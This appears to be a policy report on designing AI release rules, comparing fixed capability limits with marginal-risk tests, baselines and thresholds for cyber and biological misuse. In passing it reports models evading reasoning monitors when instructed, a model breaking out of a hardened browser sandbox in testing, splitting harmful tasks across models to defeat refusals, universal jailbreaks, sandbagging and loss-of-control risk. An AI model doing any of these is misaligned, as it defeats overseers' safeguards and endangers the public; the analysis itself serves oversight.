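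To apply a risk limit, analysts estimate the probability of each step between the release and the harm and multiply the results, so small disagreements about each step can become large disagreements about the overall risk. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps. An analyst who gives each step a 30% chance of success gets 0.24% for the whole attack, while one who gives each step 20% gets 0.03%. Both estimates could be honest, but a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the lower one. Koessler and colleagues expect that setting the limit in advance will prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but they warn that it may also encourage artificially low risk estimates.

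A risk limit also needs a frozen baseline, or it turns into a second relative test. If B₀ is a baseline that contains no comparable AI model, the limit is:

H(B₀ with m) − H(B₀) ≤ L

L is now an amount of expected harm. Measured against B₀, each of the three developers in the earlier example adds 80 percentage points of risk, not 3.2.

The other option is to limit residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. This is closer to the risk the public faces, but the developer must show both what the model can do and how well the safeguards withstand people trying to break them. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's 2023 version, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept.

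A developer can evade a residual-risk limit by overrating its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 83% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is different because OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts, and attempts aren't independent. But a refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

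For most rules, Koessler and colleagues are probably right to rely mainly on capability limits for now. Outsiders can spot and repeat a bad test more easily than they can find a slightly optimistic probability in a long chain of estimates. But a capability limit stays the same when the world changes, and Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds are often set without considering the threat landscape. The owner of the rule therefore needs to review the limit when attackers or defenses change, even if no new model is due.

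### Most limits trigger safeguards

When a model crosses a published limit, the company usually has to add safeguards and decide whether they are good enough, but the limit does not forbid release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development too. The closest the framework comes to a prohibition is a mandatory halt on further development of a Critical model, which OpenAI can end by specifying safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

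OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold on September 1, 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led work, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it.

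OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially got access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and concluded that these protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

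This did not break the framework, which never prohibited releasing a Critical model. It may also be compatible with a real fixed limit, since the two-part test applies to the model with its safeguards in place. But OpenAI did not say in its announcement of the designation how much cyber capability a determined user could still extract, or how much would have been too much. OpenAI also found that models like Astra could evade one of the safeguards, the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to. Astra was, however, less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions.

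Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Neither level bans a model's release. Anthropic's current policy does not list required safeguards for the more dangerous capabilities, so crossing CB-2 would leave more to the company's judgment than crossing CB-1, although the potential harm is greater.

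A rule meant to stop some releases therefore needs two limits. The rule could require safeguards if the model scores above 40 on the hazardous-task test with its refusals removed. The developer would then repeat the test with the safeguards on and skilled people helping the novices get around them, and the rule would forbid release if the score was still above 40. Both limits can be 40 because they apply to different versions of the model. For open weights, the second test adds nothing because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals.

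### Recommendations on intolerable risk

The most detailed advice on where to set the limit comes from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by five researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They recommend a margin of safety below the intolerable level, because tests miss capabilities and safeguards fail. They would set the threshold at roughly a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". For open-weight models, they suggest a limit well below human expert level, perhaps halfway to it.

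They also recommend setting some thresholds without counting safeguards, since users can bypass nearly all of them with clever prompts or further training. This may no longer be true of the best hosted services after Astra's improvement, but it is still true of models that users can download. The limit should be lower where defenses are slow to build. Software companies can patch a vulnerability fairly quickly, whereas new physical defenses against a biological attack are often expensive and take longer.

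Their proposed threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a model "substantially more useful" than baseline sources such as internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. The comparison leaves out other AI models, so a competitor's release would not raise the limit directly. AI-written material posted online could still raise it, as under SB 53, but a cutoff date would prevent that. Their cyber threshold has no comparison. It includes a model with enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and Astra without its safeguards would almost certainly exceed it.

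The paper holds that no benefit is large enough to justify accepting an intolerable risk. But it also says that crossing a threshold does not always warrant an immediate halt, and may call only for more risk management. This is reasonable for thresholds set with a wide margin of safety, but a rule-writer who copies a threshold from the paper must still decide whether crossing it forbids release.

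### When a developer "cannot rule out" a crossing

On August 7, more than three weeks before designating Astra as Critical, OpenAI had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concludes from these that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organizations evaluate the model before deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025.

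OpenAI took many of the precautions before it was sure they were necessary, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's framework is less clear about the duty to halt. It requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it ties the halt to reaching the threshold itself. A company could therefore continue development for as long as it remained unsure whether the model had reached it.

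The developer should carry the burden of proof, because it has the model, chooses the tests and profits from release. Wrongly releasing a model would also do more damage than wrongly holding it back. If it would do 100 times as much, it is better to wait whenever the chance that the model is over the limit exceeds about 1%.

The rule has to state how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability, because nobody can prove that a model lacks one. If "cannot rule out" means any doubt at all, every strong model will always fail. The Berkeley researchers describe two options, requiring either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the threshold.

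Suppose 25 novices complete an average of 36% of the hazardous task's steps, with a standard deviation of 20 points between novices. The average is under the limit of 40, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 44, so whether the model passes depends on which figure the rule uses. With about 100 novices and the same average and spread, the upper end would fall just below 40 and the model would pass either way. Using the upper end gives the developer a reason to pay for the larger study, while using the average lets the developer benefit from a small study that happens to come out low. Neither choice corrects for a model that deliberately underperforms or a test that leaves out the best tools.

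While a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed the limit, its response should depend on whether it can reverse the release. If the model is hosted, the developer can treat the limit as crossed, apply the required safeguards and relax them if later tests are reassuring. It should not release open weights until the doubt is resolved.

Ideally the developer would submit a safety case for independent review, as the Berkeley researchers also want. Companies can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI acknowledging this difficulty and calling safety cases an "aspirational north star." Independent testing matters even more if the limit forbids release, because admitting doubt would then keep the company from selling the model, a much greater loss than having to add safeguards.

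### Revising the limit

A fixed limit fails mainly because its owner rewrites it as models approach it. In 2023 OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. By April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reports, it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, and even "critical" ones if a rival had already released something similar. The labels don't correspond exactly, because the 2025 framework rates what a model can do separately from how well safeguards contain it. Still, the 2025 framework describes conditions for exceeding what had sounded like a fixed limit.

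The same thing may be happening again. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite eleven days after its warning about Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues point out that it removed this promise from its policy but kept the commitment to pause. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment too.

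The companies have a serious argument for allowing revisions. People wrote the first limits before anyone had seen models with these capabilities, so some were probably too strict and others too loose. If nobody could revise the limits, those mistakes would remain. Koessler and colleagues worry about locking in premature safety measures, and even the Berkeley researchers, who take a strict view, want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and can change with the evidence.

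So a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith, and a reader has to judge from the details whether it corrects the limit or erodes it. These signs point toward correction:

- The reason for the change is new evidence about harm, which would have justified the same change if no model had been near the limit. A study in which novices with full access to a model still fail in the laboratory is a good reason to raise a limit on biology. An upcoming launch is not.
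- The owner adopts the change before it knows how its next model scores, or judges that model under the old text. OpenAI did the latter with Astra, which counts in its favor.
- Revisions sometimes make the limit stricter. OpenAI's 2025 revision was mixed. It gave AI self-improvement a category of its own but stopped tracking persuasion, on the grounds that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.
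- The new limit would still stop something. Its owner should be able to describe a model that it could plausibly build within a year or two and would not release.
- Someone without a stake in the release agrees. In a survey of AI experts that the Berkeley researchers cite, between 51% and 78% supported having third parties set the thresholds.
- The owner publishes how current models score against the old limit as well as the new one.

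Each new limit is also worth comparing with the original, because small, well-argued corrections can together loosen the limit considerably. Five increases of 3 points, each minor on its own, would raise the limit on the hazardous-task test from 40 to 55.

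## Choosing which harms and which alternatives count

The relative test compares the world with a new model to the world without it, so the rule-writer has to decide what the second world already contains. The answer depends on the kind of harm. A new model may add little if it would only replace a tool that an attacker already has, but if it can cause harm alongside existing models, that harm adds to theirs, however bad those models are.

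### Misuse: when one model substitutes for another

A terrorist who already has a capable, unguarded model might gain nothing from a second one. If the two models are equally capable, this depends on three conditions: attackers know about the existing model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

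A small example shows how much awareness and switching matter. Suppose 100 people want to carry out some attack. Forty know about an unguarded open-weight model and can run it, which gives each a 10% chance of success. The other 60 rely on web search and have a 1% chance each, so the expected number of successful attacks is 4.6. A developer then puts an equally capable and equally unguarded model into an app that all 100 already use. Everyone now has a 10% chance, and the expected number of successful attacks more than doubles to 10, even though the two models have identical scores.

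Some attackers are more likely than others to know about the existing model. By mid-2026, anyone who followed cybersecurity could find out which open-weight models were good at hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two separate evaluations had found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Someone with a grievance and no technical background is less likely to have read this, and limits on biological weapons often concern whether a model would help such people. A developer that defends a release by naming a dangerous alternative also advertises it, so the name may belong in a confidential report to reviewers.

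The difficulty of switching to an alternative model also varies between groups. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. It notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can misuse them, but that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Switching may therefore be hard in the week after a release and easy a few months later. The developer should estimate how hard switching is for each group separately, because a model that an expert can set up in an afternoon may be useless to a novice.

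In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) give experimental evidence against the assumption that using two models brings no extra benefit. They paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that usually complied, and split each harmful task in two. The strong model did the difficult part, which looked innocent by itself, and the weak model did the easy but openly harmful part.

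One of the tasks was to produce software with a deliberate security flaw. Over 300 test cases, the pair of models that gained most from being combined succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Splitting the task but giving both parts to the same model barely helped either model in that pair, so their gain came from the combination. In other experiments, the weak model itself chose which harmless questions to ask the strong one.

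These percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The models are now several generations old, the researchers used AI-written test questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each attempt succeeded. The gains also varied a lot. One weak model succeeded about 25% of the time alone and only 31% with its best partner. But success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved, so Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow.

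The strong models in these experiments did not have to produce anything harmful, so even perfect refusals would not have prevented the misuse. For the relative test, a developer therefore has to test people who have both the baseline tools and the new model. Suppose novices complete 30% of the hazardous task's steps with the best alternative, 30% with the new model and 37% with both. Comparing the new model with the alternative gives an uplift of zero, but the real uplift is 7 percentage points, over the 5-point margin. The same effect can make a fairly weak open-weight model dangerous if it complies with requests that stronger models refuse.

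A relative test can still cover misuse, but the developer has to show that the three conditions hold for the attackers the rule is meant to stop, or measure how far the conditions fall short.

### Accidents and loss of control

Harm from accidents such as bad health advice grows with the number of people exposed, so it matters whether the new model's users would otherwise have used something worse. Suppose a rival's model seriously harms five people per million users and the new model harms four. If 2 million people switch from the rival, two fewer people are seriously harmed, but if those 2 million had not used a chatbot before, eight more are. A better safety record than the competition's therefore doesn't pass the test without evidence about where the users come from.

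Loss of control involves hardly any substitution, because a model that might escape human direction does not stop another model from escaping. In the earlier example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99% if the risks are independent, so the second model adds 0.99 percentage points.

Independence is a strong assumption, since developers build their models with similar technology. If the main uncertainty is whether that technology is safe at all, then if one model would escape, others probably would too. Suppose two models each have a chance p of causing the catastrophe, and let c be the chance that the second would cause it given that the first would. The second model then adds p(1 − c) to the total risk. With p at 1%, it adds half a percentage point if c is 50% and nothing if c is 100%.

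A developer could use this formula to argue that its model adds almost no risk. But to show that c is high, it would have to show that its model shares whatever makes the other one dangerous, which is a good reason not to release it. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models could also increase the total risk by amplifying each other's harmful behavior or exchanging code and strategies. More developers also means more competition, which may lead all of them to take bigger risks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of c, so a cautious rule would not lower its estimate of a model's added risk on account of correlation.

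Some critics reject marginal risk altogether for dangers of this size. They give the example of a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its work would not become acceptable if its managers discovered that another laboratory was equally careless. The critics also argue that, with only about three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the total risk should be at least a tenth, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk of human extinction is probably still unacceptable.

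Dividing the total risk by the number of developers is too simple when the risks are large. In the earlier example of three developers who each run an 80% risk, the first adds 80 percentage points, the second adds 16 and the third adds 3.2, which is much less than a third of the total. This corrects the critics' arithmetic but supports their broader point, because the third developer is as reckless as the first and does far better on the relative test just by arriving last.

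The calculation also holds everyone else's behavior fixed. If all three developers stopped together, the risk would fall by 99.2 points, about 31 times what the third could achieve by stopping alone. Whether they could agree to stop depends on their incentives. A developer that believed its own project carried an 80% risk of killing everyone would probably not want to go ahead even without rivals. Its situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the others to do the same, than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so the developers would need an enforceable agreement. A release rule that excuses a developer whenever its competitors are reckless makes it harder for developers to build the trust that a stag hunt requires.

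People who defend working at a frontier developer often argue instead that their contribution improves the odds of a good outcome, which amounts to claiming a negative marginal risk. The formula for the relative test allows a negative value, but the claim is about the developer's influence on the whole field, so tests of a single model cannot confirm it.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. To establish causation, they usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The asbestos mine owners in the earlier example could all escape liability under that test, but some legal systems abandon it in such cases and hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face the same treatment when several models contribute to one person's injury, for instance through sexual images made without consent. The case may be particularly strong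 against a company that recognized a risk and protected against it, then weakened the protection because a competitor had done so. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Any company that wants a waiver clause should get a full legal analysis, which the brief does not offer.

Any one of several developers could cause loss of control, or certain other harms, on its own. For these harms, the rule should measure risk against a world without comparable AI and leave competitors' models out of the baseline.

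### Choosing the baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a world without modern AI systems a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous one, while a pre-AI baseline normally stays fixed. The paper's example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with only 2023-level technology. Since ChatGPT was already available in 2023, a rule should list the permitted tools as well as the year.

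A pre-AI baseline shows how much more people can do with the new model than they could before modern AI, while a post-AI baseline shows what releasing it would change today. The paper warns that a shift to post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high. Specifying the baseline takes almost no effort, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to do it.

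A rule with two tests can use both baselines. The pre-AI baseline suits the fixed limit, because later releases cannot raise that baseline. The post-AI baseline suits the relative test for misuse, because an attacker chooses among the tools that exist now. Developers should publish both results even if only one determines the decision, because two models that each add 2 points over today's tools can differ when compared with the tools of 2021, with one adding 23 points and the other 2.

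A developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the developer knows its safeguards, can run both models under the same conditions and has records of how people used the old one. The comparison works well when a hosted model replaces its predecessor, because the same users move from one to the other. It works less well for open weights, since the old model stays in circulation and people can use the two together. The comparison also depends on the previous model having been acceptable. If that model was already the most dangerous one available, a successor that is only slightly worse will look acceptable too.

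Some developers compare a model's performance on a task with a human's. This comparison is useful for work the model does alone, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but it does not measure how much the model helps a person who already has other tools.

A competitor's model is the hardest baseline to get right, partly because companies may exaggerate what their models can do. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in capability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built and kept private. A rival that accepted Z.ai's description would have set its baseline too high and so underestimated its own model's uplift.

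Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, avoided this problem by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline. It still let the company relax its protections if dangerous information became more widely available in other ways. Even this narrower exception creates a bad incentive, because a company whose model reveals a dangerous technique would benefit if someone published the technique elsewhere.

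### Which alternatives to admit

A post-AI baseline should include only models that the relevant attackers could use on the day of the decision. This excludes models that a company uses only internally or offers only to vetted partners. For example, OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, so the baseline for an ordinary criminal did not include that access.

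The comparison should give people the same budget with and without the new model, because equally capable models can differ greatly in price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those rates, $1,000 would cover 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI warns that real computing costs may vary, but an attacker who needs many attempts would clearly gain from the cheaper model.

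The baseline should include what attackers can get out of the alternative, so testers have to try to get past its safeguards. What attackers can get may be much less than the alternative's full capability, but it may also be more than its developer intends. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

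Testers should put in about as much effort as attackers would, and the same effort on the new model as on the baseline. A developer that spends a month breaking the safeguards on a rival's model and an afternoon testing its own model will make the baseline look too dangerous and its own model look too safe.

Monitoring counts as a safeguard even when it blocks nothing. If someone searches the web for bomb-making instructions, the search company may keep a record that later helps the police. If they ask a model running on their own computer instead, no one else has a record of the request. The model can therefore add risk even if all its answers are already on the web.

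A developer should compare an open-weight release only with alternatives that are just as permanent, which in practice means other open-weight models and published information. The developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak or shut the model down, which makes the baseline safer. If another hosted model passed the relative test because of that jailbreak, its developer can then tighten its own safeguards, but nobody can do this for a model whose weights are already public.

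Where the alternative came from may also matter. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which means training it on their outputs. The claim is unconfirmed, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If it were true, could OpenAI or Anthropic use GLM-5.2 as a reason to relax its own safeguards?

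Attackers can use a copy of a developer's model whether it was leaked or distilled, so an estimate of marginal risk has to include it. But if copies counted in the release decision, a developer could benefit from failing to protect its models. A rule should therefore exclude alternatives that derive from the developer's own models or leaks from that decision, and require the developer to report the estimate with and without them. Distillation is difficult to prove, but at a minimum, a developer that publicly accuses a rival of copying its model should not cite the copy to justify a release.

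### An open-weight model that only matches a closed one

These rules matter most when a developer wants to publish a model that is no more capable than a closed model already on sale. GLM-5.2 shows why such a model can still be riskier. The nonprofit SaferAI compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch, found it only a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

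In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten multi-step exploit development tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose. The model evidently has some safeguards, but a careful attacker can avoid them by leaving out the motive, and an attacker who runs the weights privately can remove them.

GLM-5.2 was also less capable in some respects. CAISI and AISI both found that its results on some cyber tests were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. But it scored 21.4% on CAISI's exploit development test, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it often completed the early stages of a long attack but never a whole one. A developer that cites GLM-5.2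 as an alternative should therefore check that it matches the new model on long tasks as well as short ones.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the public cannot use those versions, so a baseline built from their scores would overstate the capabilities available to attackers.

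Suppose a closed model scores 38 on the hazardous-task test with its safeguards off. Novices score 25 using it with the safeguards on and skilled people helping to bypass them. The best existing open-weight model scores 22. A developer wants to publish the weights of a new model that also scores 38, which is under the fixed limit of 40. The uplift is zero if the developer compares raw capability, and 13 percentage points if it compares the new model with what novices can get from the closed one. But the closed model's developer could fix the remaining jailbreaks, so the permanent alternative is the older open-weight model, and the uplift over that is 16 points. The release therefore fails the relative test by a wide margin, even though the new model is no more capable than one already on sale.

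*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is inconsistent on this. It recommends lower capability thresholds for open weights than for closed models, and testing the most dangerous version that others could make by modifying the weights. That seems right, particularly since Z.ai produced GLM-5.3's gains in coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. But the framework also scales precautions to an open model's capability relative to the closed frontier. It reserves the most intensive testing for models that exceed the frontier and recommends less for those that equal it, a weaker standard in which Z.ai has a commercial interest. An open model that equals a well-guarded closed one needs the most intensive testing too, because it may be the first to give attackers that capability without restrictions.

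For biological weapons, the difference could be very large. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons. It compares releasing them with a world where no such open-weight models exist and closed models have high-quality safeguards. The essay estimates that release would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million and the increase in the yearly chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some allowance for worse pandemics. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists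 there are.

Despite this estimate, the essay concludes that the benefits of such models probably outweigh the deaths, though it does not advocate releasing them. It argues that open weights help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and that both reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which it puts at roughly 30%. One commenter objected that safety researchers had mostly used much smaller open models, so most of the benefit might be available without publishing the most dangerous ones.

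There is a similar dispute about cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. It also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive thinks defenses that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos says this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals.

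If open weights help defenders stop attacks, the relative test should include that benefit, because it reduces expected harm. Other benefits, such as cheaper software or faster research, fall outside the test, so a developer that wants them to count has to argue for a larger margin.

### Announced and forecast models

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. During those two weeks, another developer might have argued that releasing its own open-weight model would add almost no risk, since GLM-5.3's weights would soon be available anyway.

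The argument has some merit because the relative test compares expected harm over a period such as a year. If an equivalent model will be available for 50 of the 52 weeks, an earlier release mostly adds two weeks of risk. So if the announcement is accurate, leaving the announced model out of the baseline overstates the marginal risk.

But if the announcement is accurate, the developer loses only two weeks by waiting. If it releases its model without waiting and the other company then delays the weights, adds safeguards or decides not to publish them, the developer has permanently released a capability that might otherwise have stayed under control. Z.ai planned to strengthen its controls during the delay, so nobody outside the company could know exactly what it would publish. Outsiders also cannot test weights until they have them. AISI, for example, planned to test Kimi K3, another open-weight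 model, only after its developer released the weights.

Forecasts are weaker evidence than announcements. AISI found that open-weight models' cyber capabilities trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, but explicitly does not treat this as a prediction that open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even if open models do catch up on that schedule, defenders can use those months to fix vulnerabilities before the capability becomes available without safeguards. A developer that releases early because it expects others to catch up soon takes that time away from defenders.

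A rule should therefore exclude announced and forecast models from the baseline. A developer can still report when it expects others to catch up, because that affects how long the added risk will last. If it wants to count an announced model in the baseline, it should wait until that model is released and then run the comparison.

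## Putting a number on "substantially"

A rule that leaves "substantially" undefined can permit almost anything, even if it defines its baseline carefully. The rule's owner has to specify what margin counts as substantial, and the unit used to measure that margin can matter more than its size.

### Setting the margin before the results

Suppose a developer learns that its finished model lets novices complete 7 percentage points more of the hazardous task than they can with the best alternative. If the rule has no number, the people deciding can call 7 points modest, as they could have with 12, and sincerely believe they are applying the rule.

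A case from April 2026 shows how this can happen without bad faith. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons then covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help if this wording was read literally. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about. Anthropic may well have been right about the risks, but it decided what "significantly" meant after it knew what the model could do, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have read the word the same way for a weaker or stronger model.

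Koessler and colleagues give the right order of work for harms that already exist without AI. The assessor estimates the baseline risk, then someone sets the threshold before anyone estimates how much risk the model adds. The margin may depend on the baseline but should not depend on the model. Non-inferiority testing, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists as a tool for comparing marginal safety, also requires setting the margin first, because it checks whether something new is worse than the old by more than that margin.

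The owner should publish the margin before the developer runs its first dangerous-capability tests on the model. By the time training ends, everyone usually has a good idea of the final score from interim results.

### One increase in six units

Suppose 2,000 people could carry out an attack with existing tools. Each year one in 1,000 of them tries, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100 people. That makes two attempts and 20 expected deaths a year. A new model raises the number of people who could carry out the attack to 3,000 and changes nothing else, so expected deaths rise to 30 a year. Novices using the model score 33 on the hazardous-task test instead of 30, and the developer expects a rival to release an equivalent model in four months.

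| Unit | The model's increase | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 50% | How much harm there was to begin with |
| Expected harm | 10 deaths a year | How uncertain the estimate is |
| People able to cause the harm | 1,000 people | Whether they will try, and how often they succeed |
| Test score | 3 points | Everything between the test and the harm |
| Newly feasible scenario | None | Growth in attacks that were already possible |
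| Time brought forward | Four months | How much harm occurs each month |

A drafter could get this model either released or held back by choosing a margin that sounds reasonable. Setting the margin at 5 points, or at one newly feasible scenario, would allow the release, while setting it at 20% would prevent it.

Expected harm is the unit closest to what the relative test is meant to limit. To calculate it, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then add up the results for different kinds of attack. The same unit can cover very different hazards, so a developer can see whether it is tolerating far more deaths from one than from another. The inputs are hard to get, however. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from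 consulting experts because historical data is so scarce.

Counting the people who could cause the harm avoids guessing how many of them want to, which is usually the hardest number to find for biological weapons. But the count doesn't change when a model only makes existing attackers more effective. If the model above had left the number of capable people at 2,000 but doubled their chance of success, expected deaths would have risen to 40.

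Test scores are the easiest unit to measure, and published figures offer a starting point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defines a "substantial" increase as more than a detectable one and sets numerical thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model meets the threshold if it raises an attacker's probability of success, or the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. If evaluators use human experts as the point of comparison, the model meets the threshold by taking non-experts halfway to expert level, provided they gain at least 10 points.

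A 25-point increase is large when each success is a disaster. If four groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, a model that raises their chance of success from 1% to 25% adds 960 expected deaths a year and still falls just under the threshold. The Berkeley figures are also meant mainly for comparisons with web searches and technical documents. Twenty-five points would be much too generous as a margin over the best AI model already available.

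A newly feasible scenario is an attack that someone could not carry out before and now can. The Frontier Model Forum describes Meta's policy as a search for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not make possible. This unit doesn't set a margin by itself, even when the surrounding procedure is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives 75% for go/no-go protocols to a framework whose thresholds depend on what a model would "uniquely enable".

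Anterola and colleagues propose a more precise version for cybersecurity. A model reaches their lowest threshold if it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but two released in April 2026 have since done so, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. A yes-or-no threshold is easier to defend than a success rate of, say, 5%, because nobody has to justify choosing 5% over 4% or 6%.

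Whether an attack is possible still depends partly on money. The proposed test fixes how much text a model may process in each attempt, because a model that always fails on a small budget might succeed on a larger one. The unit also works only once as a relative test, because after one widely available model can complete the attack, a second that completes it every time makes nothing newly feasible, however many more attacks succeed.

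### Absolute and proportional increases

Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the increase in risk, rather than the total, where AI worsens a danger that already exists. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, and their comparison of heart attacks with shark attacks shows why. Sharks kill a handful of people in a typical year, so a 5% increase would be less than one extra death. Heart attacks kill millions, so a 5% increase would be hundreds of thousands.

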